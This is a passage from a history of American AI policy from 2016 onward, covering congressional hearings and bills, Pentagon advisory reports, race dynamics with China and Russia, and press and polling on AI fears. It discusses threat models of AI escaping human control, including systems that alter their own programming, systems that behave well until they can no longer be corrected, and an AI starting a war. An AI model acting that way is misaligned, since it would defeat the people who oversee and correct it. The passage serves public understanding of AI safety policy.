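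All four panelists agreed that it was time to start thinking about the danger. Horvitz thought it was useful to imagine the worst outcomes in order to prevent them, and he suggested that researchers could already work on how to stop systems from changing their own programming. His answer let a senator take the danger seriously without believing in Skynet, but Horvitz suggested nothing for legislators to do.

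### What the witnesses asked for

In his written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) acknowledged the fear that smart systems might modify themselves. He grouped it with attacks by outsiders and situations that a system's designers had not considered, and said that all of these "frame directions for R&D". The research he described included verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system's behaviour will stay within set limits, and work that combined control theory with machine learning to guarantee safe operation at a chosen probability of failure.

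Horvitz acknowledged that such a guarantee holds only while the system's assumptions about the world are true. That condition is manageable for a car but much harder to meet for a system that can outplan its designers, because such a system could change the world in ways they had not assumed. He asked for access to government data, better training for workers, and public money for research, including research on AI's social consequences. He thought formal industry standards might make sense later if they did not impede innovation.

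One study had estimated that preventable errors in American hospitals killed more than 250,000 patients a year, and another put the number at more than 400,000. Horvitz thought that AI systems for catching errors could save tens of thousands of these patients. Senators had no comparable estimate of the risk of extinction to weigh against that benefit.

Moore (2016) wanted the government to help develop a "science of safety, dependability, and trust", because the usual ways of checking software did not fully work for systems that keep learning. He also called for new approaches to regulation, mainly so that AI could reach the market, and warned that without them American inventions would "take root abroad". He mentioned general AI only as an opportunity, a platform for a wide range of complex tasks that deep learning might make possible. His main worry was the competition for talent. He estimated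 that each graduate with expert training in AI added $5 million to $10 million to a company's profits, and he suggested long grants to keep the top 100 researchers in universities.

The most useful proposals for general AI came from Brockman. He wrote that the field was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", although the White House council had seen a wide gap between the two seven weeks earlier. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "general". Brockman meant a system that combines several abilities and improvises when it runs into trouble, which is a much lower standard than matching a person at every mental task. Such systems could have been approaching in 2016 even if human-level AI was a century away.

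Brockman said government should monitor the whole field, forecast its progress and fund contests that measure what new systems can do. He asked the White House council's subcommittee to meet companies regularly, so they would know what to track in their own work and could pass the results to officials. He pointed out that the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought and companies were still dealing with the consequences. His proposal was a more developed version of the council's plan to watch for milestones, but companies could still decline to take part.

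He also told the senators that Musk and Altman chaired OpenAI. Both men had publicly called for government oversight of AI, but Brockman did not ask for a rule or a regulator in his statement, and he did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". So it was Cruz who brought up Musk's warning. At the hearing, Brockman said the biggest danger was instead that AI research would lose its openness.

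### Musk as an authority on jobs

Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, cited Musk too. In *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs*, Riley quotes Nelson on a CNBC interview in which Musk said that robots might take so many jobs that people would depend on the government for a living. Nelson asked what the country should do if a whole occupation suddenly disappeared. He said that Americans had just been through an election about lost jobs and that truck drivers might not want to retrain for computer work. Gary Peters of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also wanted to make sure that AI did not leave American workers behind.

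Moore found it interesting that everyone was so worried about jobs when there was such a gap in AI training. This was a poor answer to Nelson, whose point was that people who lost the old jobs might not be able or willing to take the new ones.

Senators raised two of Musk's predictions, and neither had much evidence behind it in 2016. His remark about the demon drew a joke and some reassurance, but Nelson treated the predicted job losses as a problem that Congress had to prepare for. Every senator represents truck drivers, and Congress could expand its existing programmes for retraining workers.

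Most of the hearing dealt with other subjects. According to the Computing Research Association, the witnesses repeatedly returned to federal spending on basic research, and members seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. The Hill's *Overnight Tech* opened its report with Cruz's fear that America would lose its lead in AI. The Register noted that legal liability seemed to concern those present more than general AI did.

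### The Trump administration in 2017

Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury secretary, was more dismissive than anyone at the hearing. On 24 March 2017, three months after Obama's economic advisers published their estimate for driving jobs, he told Axios that AI would not take American jobs for 50 to 100 years. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, compared the remark to climate change denial.

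Mnuchin may have been thinking of machines that could do almost any human job, in which case his estimate would fall at the later end of Brockman's range. If he meant AI of any kind, he was wrong, because companies were already testing driverless cars on public roads. Either way, the remark was bad news for anyone who wanted the administration to think about existential risk. Unemployment was by far the most politically important AI problem, and the official in charge of economic policy did not think it needed attention.

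OSTP could not make up for this. It had no director, and its staff fell from about 135 under Obama to about 35 by the end of June 2017, when the last employees left its science division. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, led its remaining technology work. He had been chief of staff to Peter Thiel, an investor who had donated to MIRI, but there is no sign that he took up existential risk from AI in 2017. Brockman's plan depended on regular meetings between companies and a subcommittee that OSTP helped to run, and an office that small would have struggled to organise them.

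### The AI Caucus

In May 2017, Representatives John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat and former chief executive, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, founded the Artificial Intelligence Caucus, an informal group of House members with a common interest and no power to write laws. Unusually for a caucus, it had no clear legislative agenda at first. Its purpose was to show lawmakers that AI "isn't evil", in the words of Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction*.

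Delaney told reporters that when colleagues heard about AI they thought of the *Terminator* films and "this notion of the singularity", the idea that machines will one day improve themselves faster than people can follow. He expected "millions of steps" before anything like that and was much more concerned about unemployment. He said globalization had been good for the country overall but not for everyone, and that government had done too little for the people it should have known would lose out. He did not want to repeat that failure with AI.

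David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson division, attended the first briefing. He had recently written to Congress opposing a robot tax and a basic income, two proposals for people who lost their jobs to machines. He thought the real problem was a shortage of skills. The caucus also heard from other specialists and from European policymakers, but IBM was an odd choice to start a balanced education in the dangers of AI because it sold AI itself.

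Musk spoke to the governors two months after the caucus began, and Delaney replied in The Hill with *Time to get smart on artificial intelligence*. He called Musk a tremendous innovator who understood technology deeply. He did not agree with Musk's assessment, but he thought that such a dramatic statement was "a challenge to lawmakers to start seriously examining this topic". This is one of the few documented cases of a politician acting in response to the speech, although Delaney only wrote an article about a group he had already started. He then moved on from existential risk, writing that AI was less about the Terminator than about new cancer treatments and better crops. He asked readers to imagine what would have happened if earlier generations had held back the telephone, and warned against rushing into regulation.

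He gave no reason for rejecting Musk's assessment until October, when he and Olson talked to NPR (2017). Olson said that Musk was playing on people's fear of change. He said of AI taking over the world, "That won't happen." He reasoned that these machines become "sort of intelligent" by learning from what they have done. That describes how the systems work but doesn't show why a much better learner would be safe.

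Delaney granted that people might imagine drones with AI killing 10,000 people in 30 seconds. But he said there would be "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before that happened, through programming, transparency and rules that government and companies made together. If progress is gradual and failures are visible, he was probably right, because engineers and officials would learn from each mistake. His argument is less reassuring about the systems Bostrom had in mind, which might behave well until nobody could correct them. In that case, people could miss most of the opportunities because they saw no reason to intervene.

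The argument also implies a role for government, since an opportunity to intervene helps only if someone takes it. Delaney seems to have recognized this. In the same interview he said he wanted federal departments to report their best guesses about AI over the next five, ten and 25 years, including the Defense Department's expectations for future weapons. He and Olson were also preparing a bill.

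### What the bill would have done

The Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Act, or FUTURE of AI Act, was introduced in both chambers on 12 December 2017. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced it in the Senate with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. Delaney introduced the House version with Olson and five Democrats. The same day, a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held another hearing on AI, *Digital Decision-Making*.

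In *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill* (2017), from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, the bill's sponsors complained that the United States had no federal policy on AI and that no part of the government was responsible for it. This was an exaggeration, though an understandable one given how depleted OSTP was. The White House council's subcommittee had a duty to monitor AI, and the sponsors knew about the council because their bill reserved a seat for it.

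The House text, the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, begins by stating Congress's belief that preparing for AI is critical to "economic prosperity and social stability" and that the new committee should give priority to competitiveness, the workforce, unbiased systems and privacy.

The bill defines artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system whose behaviour seems at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". The drafters evidently borrowed this from the White House report, which had required only the full range of cognitive tasks. Adding emotional and social behaviour makes the definition a worse fit for the danger, because a machine that surpassed every human scientist and strategist would fall outside it if it did not match human emotional behaviour. The bill did let the committee revise the definitions.

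Section 4 would have required the secretary of commerce to set up the committee, which was to advise on "the development of artificial general intelligence and narrow artificial intelligence". The section lists ten subjects for this advice: competitiveness, the workforce, education, ethics training for technologists, the sharing of data and research, international cooperation, legal responsibility, bias, rural communities and government efficiency. The committee would also have had to study questions such as how AI might create or destroy jobs, how to find and remove bias, and whether the technology would outpace the laws that protect consumers.

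Neither list includes loss of control, and the word "safety" does not appear in the bill. Several items are related to loss of control, however. A committee studying ethical standards could have asked whether developers should build systems they might be unable to switch off. Musk had put the same question about laws falling behind to the governors, but the bill applied it to consumers, whom regulators normally protect after some have been harmed. The second list ends with any other matters the committee considered appropriate. The bill would therefore have allowed the committee to discuss existential risk but not required it to.

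The committee's work would have depended largely on who its members were. The bill provided for 19 voting members: five from universities or research, six from industry, six from civil society and two from labour organisations. Expertise in workforce development, ethics or privacy was enough to qualify. The Departments of Education, Justice, Labor and Transportation were among the agencies guaranteed non-voting seats, but the Defense Department was not, despite Delaney's interest in its view of future weapons.

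The committee could have held hearings and made recommendations, but the bill gave it no power to demand information from companies. The bill also gave it no money of its own, so the Commerce Department would have had to pay for it out of existing funds. Donations could cover up to half of its spending in any year, and the bill didn't bar AI companies from donating.

### The timing

The committee would have had 540 days from enactment to report to Congress and the secretary. If Trump had signed the bill the day it was introduced, the report would have been due on 5 June 2019. The secretary would then have had up to 90 days to send Congress recommendations, so Congress might not have had all this advice to use in writing a law until 3 September 2019.

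The bill required the committee to meet regularly but to report only once, on a fixed date, and that report could easily have been out of date when it appeared. Eighteen months is a normal period for such a committee, and it is short if general AI is 50 years away, as most of the people who testified or legislated in these years seem to have assumed. But the sponsors themselves wrote that AI was changing "at a rapid clip". In February 2019, while the committee would still have been at work, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT, and at first held back the full version for fear of misuse.

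### How the bill died, and one that passed the House

The Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017) shows that the Senate sent its version to a single committee, Commerce. The committee took no action after the day of referral, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2017), even though all three sponsors sat on it. Cruz, Nelson and Peters, who had all heard Musk's name at the 2016 hearing, were also members.

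The House version went to six committees, consistent with Delaney's prediction in July that the issues raised by AI would not fall under the jurisdiction of any one committee. By ProPublica's count, it gained two more cosponsors, for a total of eight, including two Republicans. On 22 May 2018 it reached the Subcommittee on Research and Technology, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *Votes*. Five weeks later that subcommittee helped hold a hearing, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), but it did not advance the bill. Both versions expired when the 115th Congress ended in January 2019.

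Only a few in every hundred bills become law, so the bill's failure was ordinary and not evidence of hostility. Nobody was pressing the leadership to pass it, so it could fail without opposition. Delaney, its most active supporter, had announced in July 2017 that he was running for president, and he did not seek re-election to the House, so the bill lost what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur.

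A bill on driverless cars got much further in the same Congress. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in July 2017, cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 54 votes to 0 and passed the House by voice vote on 6 September. It would have required makers of automated vehicles to show regulators how they were addressing safety and to have a written cybersecurity plan. It would also have stopped states from setting their own performance rules for these vehicles. The number of cars each maker could exempt from federal safety standards would have risen in stages from 2,500 a year to 100,000.

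Carmakers and technology companies lobbied for those exemptions. Road accidents killed about 35,000 Americans a year, so members could say the bill would save lives. A federal agency already regulated cars, and the bill specified what companies had to submit to that agency. Delaney's bill had no comparable group of supporters and would have produced only advice.

The SELF DRIVE Act did not become law. Thune and Peters wrote a Senate version, which the Commerce Committee approved in October 2017. Several Democrats thought its safety provisions were too weak, and the full Senate never voted on it. Olson had told NPR that a lawsuit would settle any mistake by a driverless car, but the Democrats' objections became harder to dismiss after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018.

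### What Congress did later

On 20 March 2018 a House member introduced a bill to create a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission would look for the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security, according to the summary on Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* page. The bill reached the Subcommittee on Research and Technology on 22 May, the same day as Delaney's. The two bills had similar prospects until Congress put the commission into the defence authorization act, which passes every year, and Trump signed it that August. Horvitz, Moore and Chien became members. The commission's final report, in 2021, was mainly about how to stay ahead of China.

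A version of Delaney's idea also became law in January 2021, when another defence act required the Commerce Department to set up a national advisory committee on AI. The commerce secretary named its first members in April 2022, more than four years after the FUTURE of AI Act was introduced.

ChatGPT made AI far more prominent in Congress from the end of 2022. In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of closed meetings with experts and executives. Musk, Gates, Altman and Zuckerberg attended the first, and one in December dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Other hearings still treated AI mainly as an economic question. Tech Policy Press' *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* describes one in November, where the economist Daron Acemoglu blamed automation for at least half of the rise in American wage inequality. He urged researchers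 to think beyond general AI, arguing that it aims to replace workers instead of helping them.

Cantwell and Young tried again with the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. Its cosponsors included John Hickenlooper, who had been struck by Musk's speech when he was a governor. Unlike the 2017 bill, this bill cleared the committee, but the committee reported it on 18 December, about two weeks before the Congress ended, and it died too. The House had meanwhile set up a bipartisan task force under Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, who later introduced a bill to strengthen American leadership in AI infrastructure (BGR Group, *Federal AI Landscape Report*, 2025).

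Cruz became more opposed to regulation as he heard more about the danger from AI. In a statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, he warned against letting fear of new technology "reflexively trigger" a new system of regulation. In 2025 Cruz, by then chair of the full Commerce Committee, asked Musk on a podcast how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, and Musk said 10 to 20 percent. That May he called a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" with Altman as a witness, and afterwards told Fox Business that losing to China would be "catastrophic" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). He also led an attempt to block state laws on AI, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1.

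Other members had begun to describe losing control of AI as a serious possibility. At a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), the Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and said it showed the last humans fighting an AI army that had "broken loose from human control". He connected the clip to general AI and, unlike Cruz in 2016, he wasn't joking. But the bill he announced at the same hearing would only have stopped federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models.

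That September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that came much closer to what Altman had proposed in 2015. The bill, which did not pass, would have required developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a federal programme that tested for signs that people could lose control of them. In December 2025 Congress did tell the Defense Department to form a steering committee on the future of AI, including general AI. When House members held a roundtable on AI in April 2026, no federal statute yet required private developers to guard against losing control of their systems.

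## The Defense Department's advisers and the talk of an AI race

In January 2017 a group of scientists told the Defense Department that they saw no sign of a revolution in general AI, and that most computer scientists considered claims of an existential threat "at best uninformed". By December the White House was describing AI as a technology in which America had to maintain its lead. Officials addressed the danger that rival states would use AI against the United States but did very little about the danger that people would lose control of the technology.

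### What the Pentagon asked

JASON, an independent group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government since 1960, often on secret military questions. Its members heard three days of unclassified briefings in June and July 2016 for their report *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

The Pentagon research office that commissioned the study wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI). In its instructions, the office complained that robots worked reasonably well in orderly settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that mattered to the military, and concluded that "we must develop the science base" for AGI. Three of its four questions were about whether researchers knew enough to build the elements of general intelligence, or machines that understood people and earned their trust. In the fourth, it cited the Future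 of Life Institute's 2015 open letter and asked whether anyone could verify that such systems would do what people wanted, so the warnings had reached the Pentagon, at least as a technical question.

### Why JASON gave the fears little weight

Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, had improved enormously since about 2010, and JASON attributed this to fast graphics chips and huge sets of labelled data. It reported that the error rate on one image task had fallen from 25 percent in 2011 to about 3 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

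The group argued that this progress came one domain at a time. In 1997 a *New York Times* article had predicted that a computer would beat a human Go champion only when AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo had since beaten one by combining neural networks with practice and a very fast search through possible moves, without any breakthrough in general machine cognition.

JASON saw general AI as a small, separate area of research, known mainly for its ambition, and found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". It called weapons such as a South Korean sentry robot "not even a small step" towards general AI. The robot could ask a stranger for a password and shoot if the answer was wrong, but it was following rules and had no goals of its own.

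The advisers' report concluded that the existential fears came from dire predictions about one small field and didn't match where AI research was going. It advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on general AI "modest" and to favour systems that help people do their work, so it gave little support to either Musk's fears or its sponsor's hopes. Although people usually worry about machines taking jobs, the report treated a machine that replaces a soldier as a benefit to the Defense Department.

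### Whether that settles the question

JASON described the research of 2016 fairly, but it assumed that general AI would have to come from the people who called their work AGI, and several of its own observations count against this. It wrote that there was "no clear, bright line" between what machines could already do with images and what still seemed to need general intelligence. For example, no machine could look at a picture of a street musician and discuss whether a passer-by would put money in his tip bag, but JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on a lot of data, would manage this one day. It also noted that neural networks had themselves been neglected for years.

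In June 2017, five months after the date of the study, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind later language models. By 2023 companies were selling systems that could discuss a photograph in the way JASON had described. These broad abilities came from deep learning, which JASON had thought "may impact AGI only modestly".

JASON's account of where research was heading, even if correct, did not show that preparation could wait. As in Stuart Russell's dispute with Andrew Ng, that also depends on how long the preparation takes. JASON did not estimate this, or how far away general AI was. If general AI is 30 years away and people need five years to learn how to control it, they can safely wait 25 years, but if they need 30 years, they should start now.

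JASON's definition of general AI was also a problem, because it meant a machine that sets its own goals, while the danger Bostrom described can come from a goal that people supply. JASON itself described machines with supplied goals in its chapter on reinforcement learning, where a programmer gives the computer a score to maximise and the computer discovers which actions raise it. DeepMind had tried this on 43 Atari games and beaten human players on about half of them. The system was harmless because it could act only through a simulated joystick, but it shows that a machine can pursue a goal hard without having chosen it.

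JASON came closest to agreeing with the worried researchers in its answer to the fourth question, where it called methods for verifying AI systems "immature". It gave the example of a network that classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looks like random noise to a person, the network classified the nearly identical picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. A network's behaviour depends on so many numbers that nobody can know how it will respond to every input. JASON considered this a possible obstacle to military use, especially in lethal systems, and recommended that the Pentagon help build a proper engineering discipline for AI.

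This was good advice whatever one thinks about extinction. But if people build general AI out of neural networks, they may be unable to verify that either. JASON did not make this connection, though Russell, who could have made it, gave the last briefing the group heard. JASON cited no survey for its claim about what most computer scientists believed. It relied on the Stanford panel, which had looked no further than 2030.

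Press headlines overstated JASON's conclusion. Motherboard ran *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* and ITPro ran *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, but JASON had not ruled out a long-term threat. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who brought the study to public attention, called JASON's reports "purely advisory" though often influential, according to The Verge Today.

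### Lessons from four older technologies

Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, had worked at Bostrom's institute and published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. In July 2017, the Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study that two Harvard graduate students, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, had written for him. They thought AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, and they examined how the American government had managed each. They proposed three goals: to preserve America's technological lead, to support peaceful and commercial use, and to mitigate catastrophic risk.

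The history of arms control they drew on is mixed. After 1945 American officials seriously considered handing control of nuclear weapons to an international body, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of them. In 1899 the great powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, but in the First World War they bombed cities from the air. Computer attacks are cheap and hard to trace, and no treaty has done much to limit them. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 and a treaty banned them in 1972, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a very large programme.

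Allen and Chan compared the technologies by their destructive power, cost, complexity and civilian uses, and by how hard it is for one state to monitor another. By most of these measures, the AI of 2017 resembled cyber weapons more than the atomic bomb. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while an AI laboratory needed clever people and chips that anyone could buy. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, went further and likened AI to electricity or the combustion engine. Hardly any states would agree to limit electricity the way they can agree to limit warheads. The nuclear comparison fits somewhat better now, because companies train the largest models in data centres visible from space.

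Allen and Chan found that safety results improved when the government created formal safety organisations and gave them money, skilled staff and enough authority to win bureaucratic disputes. They therefore recommended dedicated AI safety organisations in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They also wanted DARPA to fund research on fail-safe technology, and the State Department and others to study which uses of AI a treaty should restrict.

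A safety organisation of this kind would have spent most of its time on failures in systems already in use. But it would have had funding and an ongoing duty to work on safety, and its staff would have been well placed to notice if systems were becoming harder to control. In June 2018 the Pentagon set up a different organisation, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, mainly to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Allen later became its director of strategy and policy.

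### China's plan and Putin's remark

China's State Council published its national AI plan on 20 July 2017, five days after Musk spoke to the governors. *Artificial Intelligence, Law and National Security* traces the plan to "Made in China 2025", an industrial programme from 2015. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan. It also called for China to have its first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI's security risks. American analysts mostly remembered the goal of leading by 2030, which is how CNAS (2018) summarised the plan.

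*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) described how AlphaGo's victory had impressed Chinese military thinkers. They thought such a machine might help to command a war, whereas JASON considered AlphaGo a clever combination of existing methods. Some of these strategists expected a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. This idea is much narrower than superintelligence, but commanders who reached that point would have a strong reason to let machines decide.

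On 1 September Vladimir Putin spoke at a televised lesson in Yaroslavl to mark the start of the school year. The organisers expected more than a million children to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). He began by telling them that Russia faced fierce competition from countries with more people and better technology. Later he said that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world".

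People quoted Putin's other remarks about AI less often. The Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) reported that he spoke of threats that were difficult to predict, thought it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars, and that a country whose drones had lost would have to surrender (AAP's *Putin* (2017)). Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) pointed out that some outlets nevertheless reported that Russia planned to take over the world with AI.

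The political scientist Michael Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that Putin had brought AI to "the forefront of international politics". Putin did draw public attention to AI, and he gave people a line they could quote in support of the Pentagon's strategy. But by 2016 the Pentagon already regarded AI as the key to this "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to gain an advantage over its strongest rivals as it once had with nuclear weapons and then with precision-guided bombs.

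### Musk's two answers

Musk replied on Twitter on 4 September, a day after North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear bomb. He said North Korea should be "low on our list of concerns for civilizational existential risk" (*Elon Musk predicts World War III*). He thought competition between states for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. He added that an AI, rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if it decided that striking first was the most likely way to win (Futurism's *AI Goes to War* (2017)).

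A war between governments over AI is a different danger from a war started by an AI. In the first, people choose to fight, and each government can try to protect itself by being stronger or by making an agreement with its enemy. In the second, the people who built the AI have lost control of it, and being ahead of the enemy doesn't help them. Musk raised the two dangers in consecutive tweets, and a defense official could easily respond to the first and ignore the second.

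Competition can also make a loss of control more likely, because careful testing takes time. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had shown this with a simple model. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins, and its system causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus care. Suppose each team thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster, and the leader is 0.3 ahead in skill of a rival that takes no care. The leader can raise its level of care to about 0.3 and still win, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, the chance falls to about 20 percent.

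The percentages aren't forecasts, but the model contains the best argument for treating American leadership as a safety measure, which is that a country far ahead can be careful without being overtaken. Its lead brings no safety benefit if the government uses every advance to extend it instead of giving some of it up to take more care.

### The National Security Strategy

Trump's National Security Strategy, published on 18 December 2017, listed AI among the technologies America would prioritise to keep its competitive advantage. It said AI was "progressing rapidly", from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons. It warned that rivals would combine personal data with AI to gather intelligence, and accused China of using AI to rate its citizens' loyalty. The strategy discussed how people use AI but not the possibility of their losing control of it, and it did not propose that the United States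 use its lead to make AI safer.

The National Defense Strategy, released a month later, promised to invest broadly in military uses of AI. The national security commission that Congress created in 2018 had a similar emphasis. A 2019 paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, even attributed Obama's 2016 civilian research plan to the Defense Department.

A Pentagon directive from November 2012 required designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It also required them to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which meant an enemy hijacking a weapon. The directive treated a system that acted against the wishes of its own side as a malfunction, which engineers should prevent by testing. That approach is sensible for a sentry robot, but it gives little protection against the kind of system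 Bostrom feared.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed a narrow form of the danger Musk described in his second tweet when they agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

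## What the public read and believed

In a spring 2017 poll, half of Americans agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, and about seven in ten wanted national regulation of it. Nearly half also said they had heard little or nothing about AI. Newspapers mentioned the fear of losing control of AI more often than before, but their coverage of AI was mostly about business. There is little sign that many voters considered the danger a high priority.

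### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Eric Horvitz, who testified at Cruz's Senate hearing in November 2016, had just finished a study of press coverage with Ethan Fast of Stanford University. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000 such paragraphs and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read them.

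Three people separately rated how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked the hopes and fears it expressed from a list. One of the fears was that people would lose control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet as an example. A paragraph counted as expressing a fear if at least one reader ticked that fear.

Fast and Horvitz tested this loose rule on the fear of military AI. About 81 percent of the paragraphs that at least one reader had ticked did express that fear. Requiring two votes would have removed the mistakes but lost 41 percent of the genuine cases. They didn't want to lose so many because some fears were rare. They found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. If readers were wrong about loss of control as often as they were about military AI, roughly 44 of those mentions were mistakes. Such mistakes would inflate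 the total but are less likely to have created a trend, because the same rule applied to every decade.

The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. Fears about jobs and hopes for AI in health care also rose sharply. From 2010 to 2015, "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles, along with "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups". Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

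AI coverage as a whole began to climb in late 2009, five years before Musk talked about "summoning the demon." Fast and Horvitz were not sure why. They mentioned two possible causes, progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, in California, where computer scientists had discussed whether to limit some AI research. Horvitz himself had helped lead the project that the meeting was part of.

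The newspaper covered the warnings of 2014 and 2015, but its account of the risk sometimes differed from Bostrom's. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article which explained that Musk and Hawking worried partly because machines that make decisions like humans "don't have morality". A reader could conclude that the solution was to teach machines right from wrong, although a machine that understood human morality well could still pursue a badly stated goal.

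Fast and Horvitz thought the trends suggested that more of the public believed dangerous AI might come soon. Their evidence doesn't go that far, since it shows what journalists at one newspaper wrote, not what readers thought of it. To check, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise the fear of losing control, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence, and found a similar rise. But Reddit's users weren't typical Americans either. The newspaper data also end in May 2016, before the White House report and Musk's dispute with Zuckerberg, the kind of celebrity quarrel that brings a technical subject to people who don't follow technology.

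### Business news and the tone of coverage

*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined a sample of 399 articles published in five large newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. Three graduate students classified the articles. The main topic was business and the economy in about 35 percent of them, and science and technology in about 24 percent. A threat from AI was the main topic of only 34 articles, or about 9 percent. About 65 percent of the articles cited someone from a company, and 29 percent cited a scientist.

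The students also scored how specifically each article discussed the risks it mentioned. Misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs and privacy scored highest, while the threat to human existence and the idea of a runaway technology scored relatively low. A newspaper reader would therefore have learned more about how AI might eliminate jobs than about how it might cause human extinction. This was not entirely the journalists' fault, since Musk himself had struggled to give the governors a concrete example.

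AI researchers often complained that the press frightened people with pictures from the *Terminator* films. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Garvey and Maskal used a Google program to score the emotional tone of news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage of AI was negative. They thought this belief was harmful because it discouraged researchers from talking to journalists and the public.

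Their result is compatible with the rise Fast and Horvitz found. A polite interview about human extinction could score as neutral or even positive, because the program measures the tone of the words and not what the speaker expects to happen. Fast and Horvitz had used human readers for this reason. If most articles are cheerful pieces about new products, a growing minority about loss of control will also barely change the average score.

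Headlines may be gloomier than the articles beneath them, and many people read only the headlines. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 70,000 headlines about AI to study how alarmist language in the news contributes to negative opinions of the technology. But researchers would have to ask people whether the words frightened them, because counting the words can't show that.

### The Monmouth poll of 2015

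Monmouth University interviewed 1,005 American adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015, about two months after Gates's remarks on Reddit. It asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen percent were very worried and 28 percent somewhat worried, a total of 44 percent. Twenty-eight percent were not too worried, and 27 percent were not worried at all. The margin of error was about three percentage points.

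The question was well worded. It described extinction in plain words, offered people degrees of worry, and didn't ask them to agree with a statement. Its position in the interview was less good, because it came just after a series of questions about uses of AI, including armed drones that decide which buildings to attack and machines that make safety decisions at nuclear power plants. Some people may have been more worried by then than when they picked up the phone.

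The worry doesn't seem to have come mainly from following the news. Only 12 percent of the sample had heard a lot about recent developments in AI. Of these, 44 percent were worried, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little and 47 percent of those who had heard nothing. The group that had heard a lot contained about 120 people, so these differences mean very little. But if the warnings of the previous nine months had been frightening people, that group should have been clearly more worried than the others.

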